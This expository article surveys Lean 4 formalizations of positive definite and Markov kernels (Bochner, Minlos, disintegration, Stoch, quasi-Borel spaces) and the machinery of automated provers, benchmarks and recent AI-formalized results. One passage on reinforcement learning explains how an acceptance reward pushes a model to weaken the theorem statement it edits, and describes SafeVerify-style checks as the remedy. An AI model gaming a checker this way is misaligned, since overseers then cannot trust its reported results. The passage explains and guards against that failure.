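Bochner's theorem covers the kernels that depend only on the difference x − y. A separate library by Michael Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, contains a complete Lean proof. *Bochner's and Minlos' Theorems in Lean 4*, the library's page in the Reservoir index of Lean packages, gives the statement. Let φ be a continuous complex-valued function on a finite-dimensional space with φ(0) = 1. Then φ is positive definite if and only if it is the characteristic function of exactly one probability distribution. "Positive definite" means that φ(x − y) passes the usual test with complex weights. The characteristic function of a random vector X is the average of exp(i x·X), as a function of x.

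One direction is easy to prove. If φ is the characteristic function of a random variable X, the total for points xⱼ and weights cⱼ is the average of |c₁exp(i x₁·X) + … + cₙexp(i xₙ·X)|², which is never negative. For example, cos x is the characteristic function of a fair coin toss that gives 1 or −1, so cos(x − y) is a positive definite kernel.

The hard direction requires constructing the distribution from φ alone. A Fourier transform would normally recover it, but cos x does not decay, so the integral defining its transform does not converge. Douglas's proof avoids this problem in five steps.

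1. Suppose first that φ is integrable. On one real line, take the points in an interval of length R and give each point x the weight exp(−iξx). The total becomes a double integral, which is not negative. Divided by R, it equals the integral of (1 − |t|/R)φ(t)exp(−iξt) over t from −R to R. As R grows, this approaches the Fourier transform of φ at ξ, so the transform is not negative either.
2. For a general φ, multiply by exp(−ε‖x‖²) with a small positive ε. The product φ_ε is still positive definite, by Schur's theorem, and it falls off fast enough to be integrable.
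3. By the first step, the Fourier transform of φ_ε is non-negative. It is therefore the density of a probability distribution μ_ε, whose characteristic function is φ_ε.
4. Let ε shrink to zero. Prokhorov's theorem supplies a sequence of these distributions that converges, and the limit has characteristic function φ.
5. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal.

For cos x, the distribution μ_ε consists of two bell curves of equal weight, centred at 1 and −1, each with variance 2ε. As ε shrinks, they narrow to the two outcomes of the coin toss.

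The library has to prove the first step itself, along with Schur's theorem for these functions. Much of the rest relies on Mathlib, which already had Fourier inversion, the Fourier transform of a Gaussian and Prokhorov's theorem. The fifth step is a single citation. Without Mathlib's existing results, the proof would have taken several projects.

Douglas and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved Bochner's theorem "nearly autonomously" over two days in February 2026. In the wider physics project, people wrote the basic definitions by hand and then relied mainly on coding assistants. Douglas and colleagues found that long AI proofs tended to follow known arguments, and that the code was often "merely true" instead of clear enough for a shared library.

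Mullaghy (2025), a newcomer to the Lean community's chat, had posted a file towards a proof of the same theorem on Christmas Eve and asked whether anyone else was working on it. People can easily duplicate each other's work when much of the new material is outside Mathlib.

Minlos's theorem extends Bochner's to certain infinite-dimensional spaces, and some condition on the space is necessary. On an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, exp(−‖x‖²/2) is continuous and positive definite, but it is not the characteristic function of any random vector in the space. Such a vector would have an independent standard normal coordinate in each of infinitely many perpendicular directions. The squares of these coordinates would add up to infinity, so the vector would not belong to the space.

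Minlos's theorem therefore requires the space to be "nuclear". In Reservoir's version, a sequence of norms describes which vectors are close, and each norm is much weaker than the next. If vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length 1 in the stronger norm, the sum of their squared lengths in the weaker norm stays below a fixed bound. If the two norms were the same, each vector would add 1 to this sum.

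The proof in Douglas's library applies Bochner's theorem to each finite list of vectors to get a distribution for that list. These distributions agree where the lists overlap, so a theorem of Kolmogorov, imported from another Lean library, combines them into one distribution on all functions from the space to the real numbers. Most such functions are neither linear nor continuous, so the proof then uses nuclearity to move the distribution onto the functions that are both.

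The two theorems take about 8,300 lines, and their proofs contain no placeholders or added axioms. The package also includes an example that uses Minlos's theorem to construct white noise, but this example assumes some facts as axioms.

Part of the code exists only to connect two definitions of "nuclear". A companion library proves that an important space of smooth functions is nuclear under Albrecht Pietsch's definition, while the Minlos proof uses a definition based on a sequence of norms. Combining the results in Lean requires a theorem that one definition implies the other.

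Reservoir lists six packages that depend on the Bochner–Minlos library, all under Douglas's own account. One is about Markov semigroups, families of Markov kernels that describe how a random system evolves in continuous time.

### Markov kernels and their composition

Markov kernels have much better coverage inside Mathlib itself. Degenne contributed most of it, around 10,000 lines. The definition, in the file Mathlib's *Markov Kernels*, consists of the function into measures and the proof of its measurability described earlier:

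```
structure Kernel (X Y : Type*) [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y] where
  toFun : X → Measure Y
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

An equivalent notion had been in Mathlib since 2019, when Johannes Hölzl added a measurable structure on the set of all measures, but only one short file had used it.

Mathlib defines three classes of kernel. A Markov kernel assigns total mass 1 to every input. A finite kernel assigns every input a total mass no greater than some fixed finite bound. An s-finite kernel is a sum of countably many finite kernels.

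Without the single bound, composing two kernels can produce infinite mass. Suppose the first kernel picks a whole number n ≥ 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the second sends each n to a mass of 2ⁿ on the same outcome. The second kernel assigns a finite mass to each input, but when the two run in sequence, every n contributes 1 to the mass on that outcome, so the total is infinite. The result is still s-finite, as a sum of infinitely many masses of 1. It is not σ-finite. That more familiar condition requires finite pieces that do not overlap, and a single point cannot be divided between pieces. Degenne left σ-finite kernels out of Mathlib because composition does not preserve them.

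Composition runs one kernel after another. If κ goes from X to Y and η from Y to Z, then η ∘ κ goes from X to Z, and for every measurable non-negative function f,

∫ f(z) d(η ∘ κ)(x) = ∫ ( ∫ f(z) dη(y) ) dκ(x),

where the inner integral is over z and the outer one over y. Composing the weather kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead, including the earlier figure of 0.28 for a bad day two days after a good one.

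The composition-product κ ⊗ η keeps the intermediate result. Here η may depend on both x and y, and the output is the pair (y, z):

∫ f(y, z) d(κ ⊗ η)(x) = ∫ ( ∫ f(y, z) dη(x, y) ) dκ(x).

For the next two days after a good day, this gives probability 0.64 to good–good, 0.16 to good–bad, 0.08 to bad–good and 0.12 to bad–bad. The two cases that end with a bad day add up to 0.28 again.

Degenne first defined the composition-product and derived composition from it by discarding the intermediate result. But composition makes sense for all kernels, while the composition-product behaves properly only for s-finite ones (Mathlib sets it to zero for others by convention). Mathlib now defines composition directly.

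Both operations are associative on paper, so with three random steps it does not matter which two one combines first. For the composition-product, associativity is awkward even to state in Lean. Suppose κ generates x from t, η generates y from t and x, and ξ generates z from t, x and y. In Lean, (t, (x, y)) and ((t, x), y) have different types, although they hold the same data. If ξ takes inputs of the form (t, (x, y)), then (κ ⊗ η) ⊗ ξ is well-formed, but η ⊗ ξ is not, because in that product ξ would receive ((t, x), y). Lean therefore rejects κ ⊗ (η ⊗ ξ), and the associativity equation cannot be stated in this form. A user can insert maps that move the brackets, like those in Mac Lane's coherence theorem, but these maps clutter the statement and the proofs that use it.

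The difficulty grows with the number of steps. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem concerns an infinite chain of Markov kernels, each of which gives the distribution of the next state given the whole history so far. By the theorem, exactly one Markov kernel from the first state to infinite histories agrees with the chain at every finite stage. Etienne Marion added the theorem to Mathlib and needed a special strategy to avoid moving brackets everywhere. With the theorem, one can state results about an entire run, for example that an algorithm that learns from noisy measurements converges with probability 1.

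### Measurability and conditional distributions

Each way of building a kernel also requires a proof that the result is measurable. For composition-products, the proof must show that if g(x, y) is measurable as a function of the pair, then its integral over y against κ(x) is a measurable function of x, even though x appears in both g and κ. The usual proof starts with a g that is 1 on a rectangle and 0 elsewhere, where the claim follows from the definition of a kernel. For a finite kernel, it then extends the claim from rectangles to all measurable sets, and from sets to functions by taking limits. An s-finite kernel is a countable sum of finite kernels, so the proof adds up their integrals.

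A journal article would usually leave all this out, but in Mathlib it soon needed its own file. Mathlib's *chore(probability/kernel/basic): split into three files*, an early reorganisation, gives as its reason that the author was about to add much more on the subject.

Measurability is also the hard part of the disintegration theorem, the main theorem in Degenne's library. The theorem splits a joint distribution into the distribution of one variable and a conditional distribution for the other. With finitely many outcomes, this is division. In the two-day forecast, good–good has probability 0.64 and a good first day has probability 0.8, so the chance of a second good day given a first is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, as expected. Conditioning also works in reverse. If the second day is bad, the chance that the first was bad is 0.12/0.28, or 3/7. Mathlib obtains this reversed kernel, which statisticians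 call the posterior, by swapping the two variables and applying the same theorem.

Dividing by the probability of y fails when y is continuous, because each exact value has probability zero. The general theorem instead factors a finite kernel κ from X to Y × Z as κ = κ_Y ⊗ η, where κ_Y is the part of κ that describes y alone and η is a Markov kernel from X × Y to Z. Mathlib's *Existence of disintegration of measures and kernels for standard Borel spaces* gives two conditions. Z must be a standard Borel space, a class that includes the real line and most spaces in applied mathematics, and either X must be countable or the measurable subsets of Y must be generated by a countable collection.

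For a single x, an older theorem already supplies a conditional distribution, but only up to changes on a set of probability zero. If X is uncountable, making a separate choice for each x may produce something that is not measurable in x and y together. Degenne's proof avoids separate choices. It divides Y into finitely many cells and estimates the probability that z lies in a set C, given y, by

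κ(x)(cell of y × C) / κ(x)(cell of y × Z).

This ratio is measurable in x and y together because there are only finitely many cells. As the cells become finer, the ratios form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the current one. They converge except on a set of probability zero, by a theorem that was already in Mathlib.

When Z is the real line, the proof does this for each set C of the form "z is at most q", with q rational. Each q may have its own exceptional set of probability zero, but there are only countably many, so their union also has probability zero. The probabilities that z is at most q, for all rational q, determine the whole distribution of z. The result extends to other standard Borel spaces because each one can be embedded measurably in the real line.

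The resulting kernel is unique only up to a set of probability zero. A theorem about the conditional distribution given y therefore holds only for almost every y, and gives no guarantee for a particular value that has probability zero.

Mathlib also uses kernels to avoid proving results twice. Probability theory often has an ordinary and a conditional version of a notion, such as independence. Degenne defined independence relative to a kernel, which includes both versions as special cases, and proved the lemmas once. This approach is less general than the textbook one, since Mathlib defines conditional independence only on standard Borel spaces and the textbook definition doesn't need that restriction.

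### Kernels as morphisms

Measurable spaces are the objects of a category whose morphisms are Markov kernels, composed as above. nLab calls this category Stoch and describes it as the motivating example of a Markov category. In a Markov category, one can run two morphisms side by side, copy a value and discard a value. Discarding a morphism's output must have the same effect as discarding its input. For kernels, this last rule means that the measure assigned to each input has total mass 1.

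Among Markov kernels on standard Borel spaces, only deterministic ones give the same joint distribution whether we copy the input before running the kernel or copy the output afterwards. For example, if we run the weather kernel after a good day and copy the result, the two copies always agree. If we instead copy "good" first and run the kernel separately on each copy, the two results agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

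In October 2025 Mathlib had every lemma needed for the category of Markov kernels but had not declared the category. Mathlib's *Stoch* now defines it by restricting the category of s-finite kernels to Markov kernels, and registers it as a Markov category. A theorem proved in Lean for all Markov categories therefore applies to Markov kernels without a new measure-theoretic proof.

Mathlib treats the kernel of a morphism f separately, in *Kernels and cokernels*. The file defines it, in any category with zero morphisms, as the equalizer of f and the zero morphism, which is another name for the universal map described earlier. The file also contains proofs of basic facts, including that the kernel is the zero object when f is a monomorphism, the categorical counterpart of a one-to-one map.

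This definition does not apply to Stoch, which has no zero morphisms. A prover therefore cannot apply Mathlib's theorems about kernels of morphisms to Stoch, even though its morphisms are also called kernels. A zero morphism must stay zero when composed with any other morphism, but a Markov kernel always has total mass 1, and following it with a constant kernel can turn its output into any distribution. The larger category of s-finite kernels does have zero morphisms, which are the kernels that assign mass 0 to everything.

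### Probabilistic programs in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Outside Lean, most formal work on Markov kernels aims to define exactly what probabilistic programs mean. Such a program makes random choices and can also weight each run, for example by how well it fits some data. The weights need not add up to 1, or even to a finite number, so Markov kernels are not enough. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (Vákár and Ong, 2018) builds on Sam Staton's argument that s-finite kernels correspond exactly to these programs, as long as the programs do not handle functions as values. It also proves versions of the disintegration theorem for s-finite kernels, whereas Mathlib's covers finite ones.

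Degenne compares the libraries as of 2025. Isabelle and Rocq both had Markov, finite and s-finite kernels, and Rocq also had σ-finite kernels, which Mathlib lacks. The Rocq developers described in detail how they proved the measurability of composition. Neither library's work on kernels included disintegration or conditional distributions, so Lean was a much better starting point for a proof that conditions on a continuous variable.

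Measurable spaces cannot, in general, support programs that handle functions as values. For example, a program for fitting a line to data may pick a random line, which is a function, and then evaluate it at several points. Vandikas and Sotoudeh explain in *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4* that no choice of measurable sets on a space of functions makes the operation "apply f to x" measurable in every case.

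Quasi-Borel spaces solve the problem by specifying which functions from the real line to a set A count as random variables, rather than which subsets of A are measurable. The random variables must include all constant functions and be closed under composition with measurable functions on the real line. They must also be closed under gluing together countably many random variables on separate measurable pieces of the line. A map from A to B is a morphism if it turns random variables in A into random variables in B.

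Functions from A to B now cause no difficulty. A rule that assigns a function φ(r) to each real number r counts as a random variable if φ(r)(a) is a morphism in r and a together. This definition makes function application a morphism. The usual results of probability theory still hold on standard Borel spaces.

The Lean library for these spaces has over 8,000 lines and builds on Mathlib's measure theory. Vandikas and Sotoudeh automate the proofs of many side conditions by registering their basic lemmas with Mathlib's fun_prop tactic, which proves that a complicated function has a property by breaking it into simpler functions that have it. For example, when a user defines currying, which turns a function of a pair into a function that returns a function, fun_prop proves that everything involved is a morphism.

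Isabelle had quasi-Borel spaces by 2022, and the Lean library borrows from that work. For one step, the original mathematical notes suggested that expanding the definitions would be enough. Attempts to do this in Lean failed, so the Lean proof follows the Isabelle one. The Lean library allows more general disjoint unions of spaces and covers more data types than Isabelle's, but it lacks Isabelle's worked example of Bayesian linear regression. It also still lacks a construction needed to model random programs with unrestricted recursion.

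## How a machine finds a formal proof

A library supplies theorems, but a prover has to choose and combine them. Programs that do this range from tactics for one kind of goal to teams of AI agents that write whole libraries. The general programs use the narrow ones as tools. In Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, for example, a team of agents solves one competition problem with a proof containing 1,701 tactic calls.

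### Tactics for one kind of goal

A person would prove that x·sin(x) is continuous by noting that x and sin(x) are continuous and that products of continuous functions are continuous. The fun_prop tactic works the same way, looking up a theorem for each part. Mathlib's *Tactic fun_prop* lists measurability and differentiability among the other properties the tactic can prove.

fun_prop fails most often because a theorem is missing. If a file has not imported the theorem that sine is continuous, fun_prop reports that it found no theorem for sine. Some functions also have side conditions. For example, 1/x is continuous at y only if y is not zero, and the user has to name another tactic to prove that y is not zero.

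fun_prop can also derive one property from another, such as measurability from continuity. These steps do not simplify the function and can slow the search considerably, so by default fun_prop takes only one in a row. Mathlib also has a measurability tactic, which passes goals about functions to fun_prop and also accepts goals about measurable sets.

Markov kernels lead to harder goals. To prove that an integral against κ(x) is measurable in x, the tactic needs the theorem that composition-products rely on, because facts about sums, products and compositions are not enough.

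The positivity tactic proves that an expression is positive or non-negative by working through its syntax. According to Mathlib's *tactic.positivity*, which documents an older version, each operation needs its own small tactic, which typically calls positivity again on the parts. Positivity fails on the earlier total for the Gaussian kernel at two points, c₁² + c₂² + 1.21c₁c₂, because c₁c₂ can be negative. It succeeds when the same expression is written as (c₁ + 0.605c₂)² + 0.633975c₂², but it can't find this sum-of-squares certificate itself.

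The usual tool for proving equations between composites of morphisms is Lean's simplifier, simp, which replaces the left side of a known equation with the right side wherever it finds a match. It moves all brackets to the right, so f, g and h in sequence become f followed by (g followed by h). An equation about "f followed by g" then no longer matches, so Mathlib can generate a second version that allows for a further morphism at the end. The coherence tactic uses Mac Lane's theorem to prove equations between structural morphisms. The simplifier gets stuck when a proof first has to make an expression longer, such as by inserting a morphism and its inverse.

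### Automatic provers and hammers

Automatic theorem provers such as Vampire take a list of facts and a goal, on any subject, written in a standard logical language. Vampire assumes the goal is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it derives "A or C" from "A or B" and "C or not B".

*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) gives an example from group theory. Suppose every square x² in a group commutes with every element. Then aba⁻¹b⁻¹ also commutes with every element, for any a and b. A person can prove this by noticing that aba⁻¹b⁻¹ equals a²(a⁻¹b)²(b⁻¹)², a product of three squares. Vampire finds a proof without being told about this factorization.

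SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with special procedures for particular theories (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). One such procedure, congruence closure, tracks which expressions are equal. Given x = y, it derives k(x, z) = k(y, z). Lean's built-in tactic grind combines congruence closure with case splits and a method for deciding when to apply general theorems. Its choices rely on hand-tuned rules. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) found that a learned rule that helps one proof can break another, so they use learned rules only after the ordinary tactic has failed. This way, no existing proof is lost.

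A hammer connects an external prover to a proof assistant. It selects library theorems that may help, translates them and the goal into the prover's language, and turns the result into a proof that the proof assistant can check. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. A small language model converts the goal and about 265,000 theorems and definitions into vectors, and LeanHammer picks the 16 or 32 theorems and definitions whose vectors are closest to the goal's by cosine similarity.

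The two hammers rebuild proofs differently. LeanHammer keeps only the list of theorems that the external prover used, and Duper, a weaker prover inside Lean, searches for a new proof from that short list. Bodingbauer and Kovács's Vampire-Hammer replays Vampire's proof step by step. In both cases Lean's proof checker verifies the result, so users don't have to trust the translation or the external prover.

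LeanHammer proved 33.3% of 500 Mathlib theorems that Zhu and colleagues had kept out of its training data. It proved 43.0% when they supplied the theorems cited in the human proofs, so most of its failures had some cause other than choosing the wrong theorems to use. On theorems from a project about Carleson's theorem in harmonic analysis, it proved none when it chose which theorems to use and 7.1% when the right ones were supplied.

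Vampire-Hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems (49%) in ten seconds each. Bodingbauer and Kovács gave it the theorems used in each original proof, so it did not have to search the library for them, and the 49% measures only its search for a proof. Vampire-Hammer and five other tools, including grind, together proved 64%.

Theorems about kernels often translate badly into first-order logic, where Vampire's search is most mature. First-order logic has variables for objects but not for functions, while an integral takes a function as its input. In the integral of k(x, y)f(y) over y, the function being integrated has no name, so a translator has to invent a symbol for it and add facts about how that symbol behaves. Even the rule that the integral of f + g is the integral of f plus the integral of g becomes awkward. To apply it to y² + sin(y), the prover must match the expression to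 a sum of two functions, for which it may have no symbols. Function spaces such as an RKHS cause the same problem, because their points are functions.

Higher-order logic has variables for functions, but finding a proof in it is harder than in first-order logic because a prover can substitute far more expressions for each variable. Vampire-Hammer searches in both logics. When it runs the two searches in turn, it gives the first fifth of its time to higher-order search and most of the rest to first-order search.

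Neither language has Lean's dependent types, which are types that can depend on values. For example, the integers modulo n are a different type for each n, and Mathlib's type of kernels from X to Y depends on which sets in X and Y count as measurable. *Lean-auto* (2025) describes the translator that both hammers use, which makes a separate copy of a general theorem for each type it needs. A theorem about all groups becomes one about the group in the goal. This works for a few fixed types, but a statement about the integers modulo n for every n would need infinitely many copies.

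Another, smaller mismatch is that Vampire's input language assumes every type has at least one element, while Lean allows empty types, so Vampire-Hammer sometimes has to prove the empty case separately. Zhu and colleagues also found that LeanHammer failed on goals that needed induction or arithmetic. SMT solvers are better suited to arithmetic, but according to *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026), one interface between Lean and such a solver did poorly because it had no special support for natural numbers.

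### Training on the proof checker's verdict

A language-model prover takes a formal statement and writes a proof, both as text. It can propose an auxiliary function or an intermediate lemma that no fixed rule would generate. It can also write invalid proofs, but the proof checker rejects them.

This makes the checker useful for training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several proofs of each theorem and receives a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The training program adjusts the model to make accepted proofs more likely. In a simple version, it subtracts the average reward for that theorem from each reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

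*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) credits Google DeepMind's AlphaProof with helping to show that this kind of training can produce non-trivial Lean proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover 1.5 then scored higher with larger-scale training and more computation per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also applied reinforcement learning to splitting a theorem into subgoals, which gives a model easier targets when it can't yet prove the whole theorem.

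Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes two training environments for a model that anyone can download. In one, the model receives a statement and must prove or disprove it. It gets Lean's error messages after each attempt and can try again until its budget runs out. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and completes partial proofs, as a programmer would.

A reward for acceptance favours any proof that the checker accepts, including a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the model can edit the file that contains the theorem. With probability a, it first weakens the statement, for instance by adding the assumption that the kernels are defined on a single point. It then succeeds with probability w, compared with q for the original statement. The average reward is

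aw + (1 − a)q,

which increases with a whenever w is greater than q. A weaker statement is usually easier to prove, so training makes such edits more common. Nobody has to intend this, and the model needs no concept of cheating.

The remedy is to compare the finished file with the original statements before giving the reward. Mistral AI does this in its file-editing environment with a version of a program called SafeVerify. But if the original formal statement was weaker than people intended, a proof of it still earns the full reward.

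### Retrieve, write, check, revise

After training, a model rarely has to succeed on its first attempt. An agent (a model that can use tools) can search the library, write a proof, receive Lean's errors and revise. Xu and colleagues give an algorithm for LeanBridge, an agent that did better in category theory than models without the loop. In outline:

```
Input: a formal statement S and a maximum number of rounds T

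1. Search the library for theorems related to S.
   Give the model S and the search results.
2. Repeat up to T times. The model either
   (a) requests another search, and receives the results; or
   (b) writes a proof, which Lean checks.
       If Lean accepts it, with no placeholders or added axioms,
       return the proof and stop.
       Otherwise give the model the error message.
3. Report failure.
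```

To see how this works, take Schur's theorem, that the pointwise product of two positive definite kernels is positive definite. In Lean, it can read:

```
theorem product_of_kernels {X : Type*} (k₁ k₂ : Matrix X X ℝ)
    (h₁ : k₁.PosSemidef) (h₂ : k₂.PosSemidef) :
    (Matrix.of fun x y => k₁ x y * k₂ x y).PosSemidef
```

Mathlib treats a kernel as a matrix whose rows and columns are indexed by the points, even if there are infinitely many. The assumptions h₁ and h₂ are that k₁ and k₂ are positive semidefinite. In Mathlib, a matrix is positive semidefinite if it is symmetric and gives a non-negative total for every vector with finitely many non-zero entries. Such a vector amounts to a finite set of points with weights, so this is the usual condition for a positive definite kernel.

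A run of the loop might go as follows.

1. The first search returns theorems about positive semidefinite matrices, including Matrix.PosSemidef.add for sums and Matrix.PosSemidef.smul for non-negative multiples.
2. By analogy, the model writes the proof `h₁.mul h₂`.
3. Lean rejects it, because there is no theorem called Matrix.PosSemidef.mul.
4. The model requests a search for "entrywise product". This returns Matrix.PosSemidef.hadamard, which Mathlib labels as the Schur product theorem.
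5. The model writes `h₁.hadamard h₂`.
6. Lean accepts the proof. The library theorem is about "k₁.hadamard k₂" and the goal contains a formula, but the definition of hadamard is that same formula, so the two match.

The missing theorem in step 3 would have been false. Lean's multiplication sign between matrices means the row-by-column product, and that product of two positive semidefinite matrices need not even be symmetric. So the error message led the search to drop a wrong idea as well as a wrong name.

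Lean's error messages are less helpful when the whole approach is wrong, because they can show that a particular step fails but not that a different lemma would have made the proof easy. The loop also depends on retrieval. If the second search had missed the Schur product theorem, the model would have had to prove it.

Long proofs create another problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Agents stay within the limit by replacing earlier work with a summary. In one proof about the running time of a data structure, Leanstral did this 22 times and used over 2.7 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

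### Splitting a proof among agents

Suppose that Mathlib lacked Schur's theorem. An agent could still prove the result by way of the Kronecker product of two matrices A and B. This is a larger matrix whose rows and columns are labelled by pairs, with the entry A(i, j)B(k, l) in row (i, k) and column (j, l). The plan might have four lemmas:

1. The Kronecker product of two finite positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite.
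2. A positive semidefinite matrix stays so if one keeps only some of its rows and the corresponding columns.
3. The entrywise product of two finite positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. To see this, keep only the rows and columns of the Kronecker product labelled (i, i).
4. A kernel is positive definite if its matrix on every finite set of points is positive semidefinite.

Mathlib already contains the first two. An agent can write all four statements in Lean, with "sorry" as a placeholder for each missing proof, and then derive the main theorem from them. If Lean accepts this outline, the theorem follows from the four lemmas. Several agents can then work on the missing proofs at the same time, since each needs only the statements of the other lemmas. If a lemma turns out to be false or too hard to prove, an agent has to change the plan.

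*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) argues that the best Lean provers increasingly depend on the search tools, subgoals and repeated checks around the model, as well as the model itself.

Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, measured how much a proof plan helps a model. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 twenty theorems, from undergraduate to research level. It proved 40% when given only the formal statements and 70% when the intermediate lemmas were also stated in Lean. An informal proof in English helped just as much as the lemmas but took more time and money, because the model had to translate it. DeepSeek v4 Pro worked much more slowly, but it eventually proved more from the formal statements alone than Claude did with the lemmas, so a slower search can evidently make up for a missing plan.

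Teams of agents already produce proofs with dozens of lemmas. One of AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest in the United States and Canada, has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems and took 165 minutes. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the approach can go much further.

A whole library also needs new definitions, and the checker offers less protection against errors in them. If an agent defines "Markov kernel" but omits the requirement of total mass 1, Lean will accept the definition. Other agents may then prove many correct theorems about the wrong objects before anyone notices.

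### Current scores

PutnamBench is a set of 672 formally stated problems from past Putnam Competitions. When George Tsoukalas announced it in the Lean community's chat in July 2024, the methods he and his colleagues tested had solved only one of the 640 problems then available in Lean. By December 2025, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reported solving 637 of the 672.

The same system has now solved every problem in the benchmark. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), an update from August, reports averages of 18 theorems or lemmas, 2,538 calls to Lean and about six hours per problem. Problems cost $74 on average and $1,469 at most. The agents also had the original problems in English, and they found 28 formal statements that did not match them, so at least 4% of the benchmark's problems differed from the competition's. The company's staff verified the corrections, which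 are now part of the benchmark.

Leanstral 1.5, released in July 2026, is a useful reference point because anyone can run it. It solved 587 PutnamBench problems at about $4 each, with up to eight attempts per problem. Its score depended heavily on how long each attempt could be. It solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million, and 587 with four million.

Leanstral solved 87% of FATE-H, a set of graduate-level problems in abstract algebra, and 34% of FATE-X, a PhD-level set in the same field. Mistral AI described both results as the best at the time. In the test by Cao and colleagues, however, a Leanstral model filled in some of the smaller gaps but completed very few of the twenty theorems. It could often carry out a single step, but it could seldom plan a long proof.

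PutnamBench can no longer distinguish between the best provers, and its problems never closely resembled work on kernels. Xu and colleagues point out that competition problems can often be solved with a short trick or a calculation, while research mathematics requires long work with a library's definitions.

lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* is a harder test. Most of its problems are difficult theorems that already have a proof on paper and that a page or so of extra definitions makes it possible to state in Lean. By late November 2026, Axiom Math's prover was in first place with 264 problems solved. One of them was Milnor's theorem that there is a seven-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. A solution counts if it passes an automatic check against the original statement, even if its code is unreadable or of no use to anyone else.

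## What automatic provers have proved in analysis

By the end of November 2026, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and shown that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, both with formal proofs in Lean. Such results don't show that AI systems can prove an ordinary theorem about kernels with few resources, because the work combines three tasks: finding new mathematics, formalizing a known proof, and proving a given formal statement.

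Da Costa, Mostajeran and Ortega found new mathematics in 2023 when they proved that the Gaussian kernel is not positive definite on the circle for any width. Translating their paper into Lean would be formalization. A prover that received only the result, stated in Lean, without the paper, would be proving a given formal statement.

### Formalizing known proofs

People used to formalize proofs by hand. In Hales's account, this began to change in September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become less frequent as numbers get larger. Hales calls the process "quasi" automatic because people had to give further guidance whenever the AI got stuck. Math Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* reports that the work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines, including the complex analysis that the proof needs.

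Progress was quick after that. Hales reports that in January 2026 Josef Urban described 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks and covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March, Math Inc. formalized the proof that a pattern called the Leech lattice is the densest packing of equal spheres in 24 dimensions.

That proof depends on a positive definite kernel. Suppose k(x, y) = f(x − y) is positive definite, and f(x) is zero or negative whenever x has length 2 or more. Take N non-overlapping spheres of radius 1 in a box of volume V, and let the box repeat in every direction. Give each centre weight 1 and compute the kernel's total, counting the repeated copies too. Different centres are at least 2 apart, so these pairs add nothing positive and the total is at most N·f(0). By Fourier analysis, the total is also at least N²F/V, where F is the integral of f. Therefore

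N/V ≤ f(0)/F.

Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators constructed a function f with f(0) = F. A sphere packing then has at most one centre per unit of volume, and the Leech lattice has exactly one.

Proving the inequality takes a few lines, but constructing f takes a whole paper. According to Math Inc. (2026), its system Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, given only the original paper and searching the literature on its own as needed. Along the way it proved facts about modular forms, contour integration and Fourier analysis. According to Hales, the first version was about 500,000 lines long and was later cut to about 200,000. The first version was about as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the three-dimensional case, which took people years.

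Gauss had earlier work to build on, though. A group of people had been formalizing the eight-dimensional case and estimated that they needed another six months. Math Inc. completed that case about a week before it announced the 24-dimensional one. Sidharth Hariharan, a member of the group, told Scientific American that the company had shared some partial results in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped communicating.

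In May 2026 a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks in a project called ATLAS. For someone who needs a theorem about kernels, this may be more useful than a formal proof of another famous result, because textbooks contain many intermediate theorems that a prover would otherwise have to prove first.

### New theorems about fluids, fields and primes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν under an outside force f. For a fluid of constant density, which can't be compressed, the main equation is

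∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a proof that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. If you choose a velocity that blows up and solve the equation for the force, the force normally blows up too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. The terms of the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth.

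A group of agents, with about 10,000 running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem used roughly 130 billion output tokens. GPT‑6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours, about a sixth of the total time, to formalize and verify it in Lean.

OpenAI's researchers steered the search throughout. They assigned some groups of agents to try to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to try to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

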